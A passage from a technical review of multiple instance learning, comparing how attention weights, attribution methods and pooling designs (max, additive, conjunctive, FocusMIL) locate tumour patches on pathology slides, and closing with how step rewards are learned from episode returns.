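The model calls a bag positive if its score $s$, the weighted average of its patches' feature values, is above 0.4. A tumour patch has a feature value of 4 and a background patch has 0. In a bag with one of each, the tumour patch gets a weight of 0.2 and the background patch 0.8, so $s = 0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.8$ and the model calls the bag positive. A bag with two background patches scores 0 whatever the weights are, and a bag with two tumour patches scores 4. All three predictions are right, yet in the mixed bag the background patch has four times the weight of the tumour patch.

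The classifier uses each patch's attention weight multiplied by its feature. This product is 0.8 for the tumour patch and 0 for the background patch, which ranks the patches correctly. A map of the attention weights alone leaves out the features.

Attention weights also don't show whether a region counts for or against a prediction. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, give an example from a model that predicts whether a head and neck tumour is infected with human papillomavirus (HPV). The model classified one infected tumour as uninfected. A signed attribution method showed that the tumour's border counted towards a prediction of infection and that its interior counted more strongly against it. A pathologist then found a higher density of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV infection. The attention map didn't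 distinguish the two regions.

An instance's weight also depends on the rest of the bag. In the bag with two identical background patches, each patch has a weight of 0.5, although neither contains tumour. The tumour patch in the mixed bag has a weight of only 0.2, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag both patches in the negative bag. The theoretical result that attention pooling can't guarantee learning about instances rests on the same dependence.

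### Where training puts the weight

The two-patch example shows that bag labels allow such weights, not that training usually produces them. Let $e_k$ be the raw attention score of patch $k$, before exponentiation and normalisation turn it into a weight. If the features stay fixed, the bag score changes with $e_k$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_k} = a_k (f_k - s).$$

In a positive bag, training raises $s$, so it moves weight towards patches whose features are above the bag score. For the mixed bag, the slope is 0.64 for the tumour patch and −0.64 for the background patch, so training pushes the weights towards the correct order. This is one reason attention maps often find tumours.

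However, training can almost stop correcting the weights before their order is right. If the model turns the bag score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function of $20(s - 0.4)$, the mixed bag already has a probability of 0.9997 and the negative bag 0.0003, which leaves too little error to change the weights much.

In a negative bag, training lowers $s$, which moves weight towards the patches with the lowest features. High weights on a normal slide may therefore mark the clearest evidence that the slide is normal, rather than likely tumour. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, found a pattern consistent with this on three normal CAMELYON16 slides, where the attention weights were concentrated mainly on part of the tissue, such as fat.

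Zhang and colleagues also found that, in each of their three slide collections, the ten highest-weighted patches held more than 85% of the total attention weight. Most tumour slides contain many more relevant patches than that. Of the 155 tumour slides in CAMELYON16, 129 have between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches. If ten patches hold 87% of the weight on a slide with 9,000 patches, their average weight is about 6,000 times that of the remaining patches. On an ordinary colour scale, nearly all of a large tumour would look the same as healthy tissue.

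Zhang and colleagues' model, ACMIL, spreads the attention weight by randomly setting some of the ten highest weights to zero during training and rescaling the others. It also uses several attention branches and penalizes them for attending to the same patches. On CAMELYON16, the random masking cut the share of weight held by the top ten patches from 0.87 to 0.6. The complete model raised the localization score from 0.399 to 0.423 on the dataset's standard measure, which is based on how much tumour a model finds at fixed false-alarm rates. This gain is small for such a large change in the weights, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how much it varied across runs. In a later comparison by Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues, ACMIL did no better than plain attention on CAMELYON16 patches.

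Spreading the attention weights can make a map look more complete without changing the order of its patches, and the AUC then stays the same. Concentrated weights are a more serious problem when they leave out a whole type of tumour. On one CAMELYON16 slide, the tumour patches formed two visually distinct groups, and plain attention gave little weight to one of them. One of ACMIL's five branches attended to that group.

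### Key instances that the weights miss

*Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network responds to key instances that its attention weights fail to highlight. The tests used bags of 400 handwritten digits, which were positive if they contained a 9, and the colon and breast tissue datasets that Ilse and colleagues had used. Attention pooling classified 99.6% of the digit bags and 90.9% of the colon images correctly, compared with 80.4% and 86.8% for a model that takes the maximum of instance scores. But the maximum model identified key instances better on both datasets, as measured by F1 score. On breast tissue, attention pooling was better at both classifying images and identifying key instances.

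They then left the trained network unchanged and altered its input. Whenever the model classifies a bag as positive, their method adjusts the pixels to make the model more confident, while a penalty pulls all pixel values towards zero. Each step is

$$X \leftarrow S_\lambda\big(X - \eta \nabla \ell(X)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the predicted label, $\eta$ is the step size, and $S_\lambda$ moves each value towards zero by up to $\lambda$. This strengthens the parts of the image that support the prediction and weakens the rest. After 100 to 200 steps, Shin and colleagues computed the attention weights again. The weights now covered more of the key instances, and the F1 scores improved. The network had evidently learned features of positive instances that its original weights didn't reveal.

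The method has two limitations. Shin and colleagues used the best of five thresholds for each model and dataset, and finding the best one requires instance labels. The altered image also reinforces whatever the model already relies on, so if a model had learned to detect ink, the ink would stand out more.

In *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020) asked how well attention trains the instance predictions. Their alternative to attention runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each instance's prediction $h_k$. The bag prediction is the $h_k$ of the instance with the highest $h_k/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. They argue that predictions for healthy patches should vary more because these patches occur in both positive and negative bags,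 which gives the network conflicting training signals.

On CAMELYON16, certainty pooling had a higher instance AUC than attention pooling at every training set size. Gildenblat and colleagues calculated the AUC within each tumour slide and averaged across slides, so differences between slides couldn't inflate it. They compared predictions, not attention weights, so the result suggests that the problem can extend beyond the weights to what the network learns about instances. However, they averaged only the best 10 of 20 runs for each method, so the results don't show how often training went badly.

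### Removing instances to test an explanation

Removing instances is a more direct test of whether a score reflects how the model works. If the highest-scoring instances support the prediction, removing them first should make the bag score fall quickly. The weights fail this test in the mixed bag. The background patch has the highest weight, but removing it raises the bag score from 0.8 to 4 because the tumour patch then has a weight of 1.

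The attribution methods of Early and colleagues get the order right, but their numbers differ:

| Score for the mixed bag | Tumour patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight times feature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Single | 4 | 0 |
| One Removed | 0.8 | −3.2 |

One Removed gives the background patch a strongly negative score, although the patch adds nothing to the sum and lowers the bag score only by taking weight from the tumour patch. The negative score is useful to someone who wants to know how the patch affects this model's output, but not to someone looking for evidence against a tumour, because the patch contains no sign that the tissue is healthy.

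Early and colleagues applied several methods to the same trained attention models, so differences between the results come from the scores, not from training. Their measure, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, counts the top positions most and equals 1 if all key instances are ranked above all others.

| Score | Photographs | Four-class digits | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
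| Single | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| One Removed | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| MILLI | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

MILLI, a method based on sampled subsets of the bag, did best on the digits, where the class depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In a bag with both, an 8 is evidence against the class "9 only". Attention and MILLI both highlighted the two digits in an example bag, but only MILLI showed which classes each digit counted against. One Removed did badly on colon tissue, where instances don't interact, because the many positive instances were redundant.

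Attention locates instances somewhat better than these results suggest. Early and colleagues averaged over several classes, and attention must use the same ranking for all of them. The effect is clearest in their removal test on the photographs, where attention beat a random order by only 0.005, compared with 0.302 for Single. Removing the object from a photograph lowers the score for the object's class and raises the score for "no object". Because attention uses one ranking for both classes, these changes largely cancel in the average, even if the weights identify the object perfectly.

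Hense and colleagues tested larger bags and used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the model's output among its inputs, working backwards one layer at a time. At the attention layer, LRP treats the weights as constants. Feature $d$ of patch $k$ then receives

$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_j a_j h_{jd}}\, R(z_d),$$

where $R(z_d)$ is the part of the output already assigned to feature $d$ of the bag vector. Adding up a patch's features gives its score. In the two-patch example, LRP gives 0.8 and 0, the same as weight times feature.

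The first tests used bags of digits in which the evidence was known. In one task, the digits 4, 6 and 8 counted for the positive class and 5, 7 and 9 counted against it. The attention model had a bag AUC of 0.97, but its weights scored only 0.45 for separating supporting and opposing digits from the rest, while random scores got 0.42. Single scored 0.89 and LRP 0.91. In another task, a bag was positive if it contained two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, so a 1 mattered only alongside a 0 or a 2. Single fell to 0.73 because it ignores the other digits in the bag, and LRP fell to 0.77.

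For real slides, Hense and colleagues removed patches from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the curve of the model's prediction. A lower area means that the prediction fell sooner, so the scores are more faithful to the model. The results for attention pooling, on correctly classified slides, were:

| Order of removal | Metastases (CAMELYON16) | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 gene mutation |
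|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention weight | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Single | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

In tests by Hense and colleagues, attention clearly beat a random order for metastases, lung cancer type and TP53, but was barely better than random for HPV. It was worse than Single and LRP on all four tasks. They conclude that attention isn't faithful outside the simple task of finding metastases, which is slightly too strong given the results for lung cancer type and TP53.

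Single also has problems in models that mix information between patches. With TransMIL, its area for TP53 was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for attention and 0.24 for LRP. On the misclassified HPV slide, Single scored every patch between 0.95 and 0.97, even though the slide's prediction was close to 0. This fits the problem Liu and Ji noted with scoring a patch as a bag of one.

A complementary test adds patches instead of removing them. *ReaMIL* (2026) measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as diagnostic regions are added, and how few patches are enough for the diagnosis. It warns that patches with high attention may be redundant or spurious, and may not be enough for the correct prediction.

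*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) questions whether attention explains MIL models and proposes training that measures and optimises how much attention contributes to the slide prediction. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a good heatmap doesn't show how a model combines evidence from different regions. In the task with consecutive digits, for example, a map could highlight a 1 and a 2 without showing that they count only as a pair. Symb-xMIL measures how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules.

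Language researchers had a similar dispute in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text classifiers often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They trained models to make similar predictions with different weights, but those weights did poorly in a diagnostic test. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argued that the earlier results didn't rule out attention as an explanation. The two-patch example gives some support to both sides. Swapping its weights leaves the mixed bag positive but raises the score from 0.8 to 3.2. Getting 0.8 again with the swapped weights requires changing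 the tumour feature from 4 to 1, which produces a different model.

### Faithful to the model or true of the instance

A score is faithful if it reflects how the model makes its prediction, and true if it matches the instance's actual label. Removal tests measure faithfulness and comparison with instance labels measures truth, but a score can pass either test and fail the other.

If a model recognises tumour slides by a dot of ink, an attribution that gives the ink patch 1 and every other patch 0 is perfectly faithful to the model, because removing that patch changes the prediction. But the attribution is useless for locating the tumour. A pathologist's outline shows where the tumour is but doesn't explain the model's prediction, which would stay the same if the whole tumour were removed.

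Additive pooling adds up a score for each instance to get the bag prediction, so Hense and colleagues describe its scores as faithful by design and leave it out of their removal tests on slides. In their digit experiments, these scores reached only 0.68 when compared with the known evidence in the task with supporting and opposing digits, while LRP reached 0.91 on the attention model. The additive model was also worse at classifying the bags, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.97. Its scores could describe its own calculation exactly and still be wrong about the digits, because the model hadn't learned the rule as well.

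For many medical tasks, nobody knows the true instance labels. Pathologists can outline a tumour, but they can't mark every patch that indicates a TP53 mutation, and a single patch may be informative only in combination with others. Hense and colleagues therefore replace instance labels with evidence scores, which can be positive or negative and depend on the rest of the bag. They acknowledge that the true scores are often unknown in practice, so on real slides they could test only faithfulness.

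This matters most when researchers use heatmaps to discover new biomarkers. If slides from patients with a mutation are stained differently, a model may learn the stain, and a faithful map will highlight it. A removal test can't distinguish the stain from a real effect of the mutation, since the prediction falls either way. A pathologist who recognises the stain can reject the finding, so faithful maps are useful for finding faults in a model. If the pattern is unfamiliar, the map alone can't show whether the mutation causes it, and researchers need slides on which the stain and the mutation don't occur together.

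## Models built so that instance scores must explain the bag prediction

Attention pooling can predict a bag's label without scoring any instances. Other designs calculate the bag prediction from instance scores, so the scores fully account for it. Several groups have tested whether this constraint makes instance scores more accurate and whether it makes bag predictions less accurate, though most of these groups had designed one of the models they compared.

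### The case for max pooling

mi-Net takes the highest instance score as the bag prediction, which stops it from treating harmless tissue as evidence that a slide is normal.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correlation to Causation*, claim that max pooling also prevents many shortcuts on tumour slides. The paper revises the 2024 work in which Liu and colleagues tinted patches green. It separates a patch's content, such as tumour or fat, from its environment, such as the stain or the scanner. The main assumptions are that every environment and every kind of normal tissue found on tumour slides also occurs on some normal slide. A model that gave high scores to patches with a purple stain would therefore also give high scores to normal slides with that stain, which would raise its loss. Liu and colleagues conclude that any max-pooling model that minimizes the training loss must score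 patches by their tumour content alone.

That conclusion is too strong, because the assumptions apply to stain and tissue separately. Suppose laboratory A uses a pink stain and laboratory B a purple one, and both supply tumour and normal slides. Fat appears on all of B's tumour slides and on A's normal slides, but never on B's normal slides. Both assumptions hold, since each stain and each normal tissue appears on some normal slide. Yet a model that flags tumour on pink slides and fat on purple slides classifies every training slide correctly without ever flagging a tumour from B.

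A finding from the same paper also counts against the theorem. On CAMELYON16, mi-Net fitted the training slides almost perfectly, but its predictions for validation slides were close to random and its patch predictions failed almost completely. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorization. Max pooling needs only one high score per tumour slide, so a flexible network can reach nearly the lowest possible training loss by learning to recognise one arbitrary patch from each slide, without learning what tumours have in common.

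Memorization happened in only some runs. Over five runs, mi-Net's slide AUC averaged 0.757 with a standard deviation of 0.122. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the average to 0.801 and cut the standard deviation to 0.027. It also raised the patch F1 score from 0.298 to 0.384.

### CausalMIL and FocusMIL

Two later designs keep the maximum and limit the information the network can retain about each instance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed CausalMIL in the 2022 paper *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an instance into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. According to Liu and colleagues, CausalMIL constrains the compressed form of only the highest-scoring instance in each bag.

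FocusMIL, from Liu and colleagues, constrains all the instances and drops the reconstruction. It encodes each patch as a probability distribution over 35 numbers, draws a sample $z$ from that distribution, and scores the sample. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(Y \mid z^*) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right],$$

where $z^*$ belongs to the highest-scoring patch. The second term measures how far a patch's distribution $q$ lies from a fixed bell curve $p$. Storing details about a patch moves $q$ away from $p$ and raises the loss, so remembering a detail that helps with only one slide is seldom worthwhile.

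The strength of this penalty, $\beta$, had a large effect on CAMELYON16, where the slide AUC was 0.71 without the penalty, 0.87 at $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.77 at $\beta = 1$. The penalty made almost no difference on a set of lung cancers, where tumours are large and distinctive.

FocusMIL also trains on three slides at a time. If the highest-scoring patch on a difficult tumour slide is healthy, an obvious tumour on another slide can partly offset the incorrect training update. On the standard CAMELYON16 localization measure, FocusMIL scored 0.365 with three slides per step and 0.346 with one, compared with 0.243 for attention pooling.

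Liu and colleagues compared all these designs on CAMELYON16, first with features from a network trained on everyday photographs and then with features from one trained on pathology images. They also used the photograph-based features to train models on CAMELYON17 slides from three hospitals and test them on slides from two others.

| Model | Slide AUC, photograph features | Patch AUPRC, photograph features | Slide AUC, pathology features | Patch AUPRC, pathology features | Slide AUC, new hospitals |
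|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| mi-Net | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| CausalMIL | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| FocusMIL | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

On CAMELYON16, all four alternatives gave far better patch scores than attention pooling and classified slides almost as well. On slides from new hospitals, mi-Net and CausalMIL fell to chance, which Liu and colleagues again attribute to memorization. With pathology-trained features, the two models reached slide AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95 there, compared with 0.93 for attention pooling. The new-hospital tests had no patch results, so we don't know whether FocusMIL's maps also stayed accurate.

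FocusMIL's advantage over other max-pooling models was mostly in slide predictions and stability. Its slide AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for mi-Net trained with dropout, but its patch F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.400 compared with 0.384. With the photograph-trained features, CausalMIL had a higher patch AUPRC than FocusMIL. FocusMIL's lead on patches was clearer with the better features.

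The comparison isn't fully independent, because Liu and colleagues designed FocusMIL and two of them had worked on CausalMIL. None of them designed conjunctive pooling, so its good patch results are more persuasive.

The attention baseline is also weak in one respect, because its patch scores are normalised attention weights, while the max-pooling models use the outputs of an instance classifier. Part of the gap therefore comes from which number the researchers used as the patch score. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) found that attention distributions oscillated between training epochs in four attention-based methods on two slide collections, so a baseline's map may also depend on when training stopped. Their method keeps attention but stabilises it with a second, "anchor" model. Adding the anchor and changing how the weights are normalised improved existing methods' F1 scores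 by up to 10.73%.

Max pooling was less accurate than attention pooling on bags in the comparison by Baručić and Kybic. The slide AUC of their max-pooling model, mi-Net, was 0.08 lower, although it was slightly better on patches. They suggest that CAMELYON16 is hard for mi-Net because so few patches on a tumour slide are positive.

### Contributions that add up

Additive pooling computes the bag score as a sum of instance contributions $c(a_k h_k)$, where $c$ is the classifier. Each contribution can be positive or negative and can differ between classes, so it shows which classes a patch counts for or against, which attention maps leave ambiguous. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design and showed that it can be added to other models by changing only the last step.

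They also claim that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. A Shapley value is an instance's average effect on the prediction over every order in which the instances could join the bag. The claim holds only if the attention weights stay fixed as instances join, but normal attention weights change because they must sum to one. In the earlier two-patch example, the tumour patch had a weight of 0.2 and a feature of 4, and the background patch had a weight of 0.8 and a feature of 0. With a classifier that passes its input through unchanged, the contributions are 0.8 and 0. If the tumour patch joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 4, and the background patch then lowers it to 0.8. In the other order, the background patch adds 0 and the tumour patch adds 0.8. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 2.4 for the tumour patch and −1.6 for the background patch. The contributions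 add up to the final score, but they don't show how the score would change if a patch were missing.

In tests by Javed and colleagues, replacing attention pooling with additive pooling raised slide AUC on CAMELYON16 from 0.750 to 0.846, but changed it by at most 0.005 in either direction on lung and kidney cancer subtypes. Scoring CAMELYON16 patches by their contributions to the slide prediction gave an AUPRC of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for attention weights. Both sets of scores came from the same additive model, so this comparison measures the benefit of using contributions instead of weights, not whether additive training locates tumours better than ordinary attention training. Javed and colleagues report no error bars.

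Baručić and Kybic could not replicate the gain on slides. In their CAMELYON16 comparison, additive pooling scored lower than attention pooling on both slides and patches, but its results varied so much between runs that the differences are only about 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors.

A third group, which had designed neither method, found that the two classified slides about equally well. In *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) trained both on 694 lung slides, balanced between those with and without tumour. The AUC was 0.96 for additive pooling and 0.97 for attention pooling. The two methods highlighted different regions, and Afonso and colleagues couldn't determine which was right because they had labels only for whole slides. They also noticed that the original additive model's activation function narrowed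 its attention, so some reported differences between the methods may come from such details.

### Separate weights and predictions

*Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) introduced conjunctive pooling, the design that Jang and Kwon's theory favours. Each instance contributes $a_k\,c(h_k)$, so it needs both a high weight and a strong prediction to contribute much. If $c$ is linear with no constant term, conjunctive and additive pooling are identical, because $c(a_k h_k) = a_k\,c(h_k)$.

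The original tests used time series, with each time point as an instance. On the synthetic WebTraffic data, results for the most accurate of three network types were:

| Pooling | Accuracy | Ranking of relevant time points (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of features | 0.934 | 0.707 |
| Attention | 0.936 | 0.420 |
| Instance | 0.938 | 0.704 |
| Additive | 0.940 | 0.684 |
| Conjunctive | 0.940 | 0.694 |

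Conjunctive pooling located the time points far better than attention weights did and was just as accurate on whole series. But a plain mean of features did at least as well when Early and colleagues scored time points with class activation mapping, which applies the final classifier's weights to each time point separately. When the classifier is linear, averaging features and then classifying gives the same result as classifying and then averaging, so the older model's prediction could already be decomposed exactly into instance scores without changing the model.

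On 85 real datasets, which have no labels for time points, conjunctive pooling had an average accuracy of 0.846, compared with 0.827 for attention and 0.841 for the mean of features. In a removal test, where a score of zero is no better than a random order, conjunctive and additive pooling both scored about 5.8 and attention scored 0.4. Like other removal tests, it measures only how faithfully the instance scores reflect the model.

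### Training on estimated instance labels

Baručić and Kybic kept the attention model and changed its training. Their method applies the bag classifier $g$ to single instances as well as to the bag vector, and trains it on both. In a negative bag, every instance has a target of 0. In a positive bag, the target for instance $k$ is

$$\pi_k = \frac{a_k}{\max_j a_j}.$$

If a hundred tumour patches have equal weights, each weight is at most 0.01, but each patch's target is 1. These targets correct the dilution that makes large tumours look faint on an attention map. The method also trains $g$ on individual patches, so it avoids the mismatch that Liu and Ji found when a classifier trained only on pooled features scores a single instance.

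Early in training, the attention weights are unreliable, so the instance loss starts with a weight of 0.001. This weight doubles every epoch until it reaches 1 in the eleventh. In Baručić and Kybic's own tests, the new training raised attention pooling's patch AUC on CAMELYON16 by 0.035, which is small relative to the variation between runs, and did not reduce slide-level performance. The gains on digits and faces were smaller.

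Errors in the attention weights carry over into the targets. On every positive slide, the patch with the highest weight gets a target of 1, even if it shows ink. A tumour patch with a tenth of the highest weight gets a target of 0.1, which trains the model to score it as probably healthy.

SMMILe computes its prediction for a slide from its predictions for the patches, and refines its estimated patch labels during training. Gao and colleagues, who designed it, reported that it detected more of the tumour than attention-based models on most datasets, but differed little from them in classifying slides. Like Baručić and Kybic's method, SMMILe has no independent check on the labels it estimates.

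### An exact account of the wrong cause

A decomposition is exact if the contributions add up to the bag score. If ink always appears with tumour in the training data, an additive model can assign the whole score to the ink and none to the tumour, and the decomposition will still be exact.

Javed and colleagues found real errors of this kind. On one kidney slide, their model predicted the wrong cancer subtype because it classified adrenal gland tissue, which was rare in the data, as that subtype. On several healthy CAMELYON16 slides, it predicted cancer because of germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes. The exact contributions made both causes easy to find, whereas the attention map did not explain a germinal-centre error. But the wrong slide predictions drew attention to these errors. If germinal centres had appeared mainly on tumour slides, the same mistake would have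 improved the predictions, leaving no reason to look for it.

The green-tint test shows that a well-designed decomposition can fail badly. Conjunctive pooling had a slide AUC of 1.00 in training, when the tint was on normal slides, and 0.000 at test, when it was on tumour slides, so it had learned to treat the tint as evidence against cancer. Its patch F1 score was 0.099, compared with 0.395 on untinted data. About 40% of CAMELYON16 slides contain tumour, and 12.7% of the patches on the tumour slides in the test set are positive, so flagging every patch would give an F1 score of roughly 0.10. The model's patch scores therefore appear to have been no more useful for locating tumour than flagging every patch, even though they gave each patch's exact contribution to the slide prediction.

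mi-Net, CausalMIL and FocusMIL resisted the tint, with slide AUCs of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.87. DSMIL, which combines attention with a max-pooling instance classifier, had a slide AUC of only 0.38, but its patch F1 score was 0.31. Its instance classifier stayed fairly useful while its slide predictions followed the tint.

Debiasing the bag prediction didn't help either. *Interventional Bag Multi-Instance Learning On Whole-Slide Pathological Images* (2023) shows unreasonable attention maps for correct predictions. Its method adjusts the prediction for a slide's general context, which it treats as a confounder, a factor that creates a misleading correlation between slides and labels. In Liu and colleagues' tint test, this method had a slide AUC of 0.000.

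Unlike the artificial tints, blur occurs naturally when laboratories prepare slides. On several normal slides, an attention-based model, DTFD, gave high tumour scores to blurred tissue, while FocusMIL flagged nothing. Liu and colleagues say they did not pick the models for this comparison, and both had slide AUCs of about 0.87. The comparison shows only a few example slides, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

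Max pooling does not stop a model from giving high scores to a marker that occurs only with the disease. Some tumours cause dense fibrous tissue to form around them, and this tissue is rare on normal slides. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model may use both the tumour and the fibrous tissue as evidence. They consider this acceptable if the pattern is stable between training and test data, and note that pathologists also use such tissue as a diagnostic clue. This is a reasonable defence of the slide prediction, but it does not justify the map of patch scores. If a slide has 50 tumour patches and 100 fibrous ones and the model flags them all, the diagnosis is right but two thirds of the flagged patches contain no tumour.

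Some researchers want models to explain what they detect in a region as well as how much the region contributes to the prediction. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) criticises additive pooling because its heatmap offers users limited insight. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, build their classifier on concepts that people can interpret and let users intervene in the model. They report classification results comparable to the best MIL models on two datasets. A pathologist could reject a concept that is obviously ink, but fibrous tissue is harder to handle because it is a legitimate clue to the diagnosis even though it should not be marked as tumour.

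### What a few instance labels can add

Instance labels can distinguish a tumour from anything that always occurs with it, which bag labels cannot. The best measurement of their value comes from a model that Baručić and Kybic trained on every instance label. Labelling 240 slides this way would take about 2.2 million patch labels. The model's instance AUC was only 0.024 higher than the joint classifier's on CAMELYON16 and about 0.05 higher on the faces. It was no better at classifying whole CAMELYON16 slides.

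Those figures suggest that a small set of ordinary instance labels would add little to the average AUC on CAMELYON16, where bag labels already work well. Labels aimed at a specific error might still help a lot. For example, a few dozen labels on fibrous tissue could supply the negative examples that the normal slides lack. Baručić and Kybic tested training with no instance labels and with all of them, but nothing in between.

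Active learning tries to choose the labels that will help most. *Active Learning Enhances Classification of Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (2023) combines it with attention pooling and an instance classifier. The instance classifier's loss dominates early in training and then fades, to help the model converge. Baručić and Kybic use the opposite schedule because their estimated labels are poor at first. Expert labels are reliable from the first epoch, so there is less reason to delay them.

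Javed and colleagues had a pathologist outline all the cancer on the 129 CAMELYON16 test slides and used the outlines only to evaluate the maps. Contributions scored 0.42 and attention weights 0.36, a difference they couldn't have measured with slide labels alone.

Checking for false alarms takes far fewer labels than checking for missed tumour. On normal slides it takes no patch labels, because every flagged patch is a false alarm. On tumour slides, if 30% of the flagged patches show ink or fibrous tissue, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such patch 99.9% of the time. But if 1% of the unflagged patches contain tumour, a random sample of 20 will contain no tumour 82% of the time, and a pathologist would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding any.

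## Step rewards learned from episode returns

If the evidence from slides carries over to episodes, a model can predict returns accurately and still give the steps the wrong rewards. It will probably credit steps that merely accompany success, as slide models flag the fibrous tissue around a tumour, and miss some steps that mattered. For example, if a robot beeps whenever it hands over a parcel, the model might reward the beep instead of the handover.

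Episodes also differ from slides in ways that change these errors. Steps come in order and depend on one another, so opening a chest may be worth something only if the agent picked up the key fifty steps earlier. Returns are often sums of step rewards. A max-pooling model can give low scores to most of a tumour and still classify the slide correctly, but a model that misses a step reward of 1 predicts a return that is 1 too low, unless it adds the missing amount to another step. Missed credit therefore tends to go to the wrong step. An agent trained on the learned step rewards also produces new episodes, with more of whatever behaviour the model overrates, whereas a heatmap doesn't change the tissue it describes.

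### Five tasks with known step rewards

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) treated episodes as bags and their returns as bag labels in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They knew the true reward of every step in their five simulated tasks but gave the models only the returns as labels.

In four of the tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns points in a treasure zone. In Timer, the agent loses one point for each step in the zone during the first half of the episode and earns one point per step in the second half. In Moving, the zone slides left and right. In Key, the zone gives points only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone, and in Charger the points depend on how long the agent has spent charging. The models are given the agent's position but not the time, the key or the charge,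 so they have to infer these from the earlier steps. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, rewards a spacecraft for standing on a landing pad for 50 steps and then taking off and hovering.

The simplest model scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a small memory at each step. The embedding model predicts the return from the memory at the end of the episode and has no step rewards of its own. Early and colleagues calculate them afterwards by asking the model, after every step, what the return would be if the episode ended there. If $g'_t$ is that prediction, the reward for step $t$ is

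$$r'_t = g'_t - g'_{t-1}, \qquad g'_0 = 0.$$

The two instance models output a reward $r'_t$ at every step. During training, the loss compares the sum of these rewards, $G' = \sum_t r'_t$, with the true return. One of the models also has a skip connection that passes the current step's features directly to the output, so its memory only has to store what happened earlier.

The table gives mean squared errors on test episodes. The step errors for Lunar Lander are in units of 0.00001.

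| Task and error | Separate steps | Embedding LSTM | Instance LSTM | Instance LSTM with skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, return | 130.8 | 3.15 | 7.31 | 0.61 |
| Timer, step | 0.217 | 101.8 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| Moving, return | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Moving, step | 0.068 | 3.033 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| Key, return | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Key, step | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Charger, return | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
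| Charger, step | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander, return | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| Lunar Lander, step | 7.5 | 120.2 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

On Lunar Lander, the embedding model predicts returns best, but its step error is 16 times that of the instance model with the skip connection. In the task's original units, the embedding model's typical error is about 3.5 points per step, although no step is worth more than 2.2 points.

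The gap between return error and step error is even larger on Timer. The true step rewards there are −1, 0 or 1, and the embedding model's return predictions are typically off by less than 2 points, yet its mean squared step error is 102. The step errors can cancel because the differences between successive predictions always add up to the final prediction, whatever the predictions in between. For example, an error of +71 at one step and −71 at another gives a mean squared error of 101 over 100 steps and leaves the return unchanged. Every training episode in this task lasted 100 steps, so the training loss never penalised bad predictions for shorter episodes. The step error also varied greatly between the ten training runs (standard error 60), so a few very bad runs may account for most of it.

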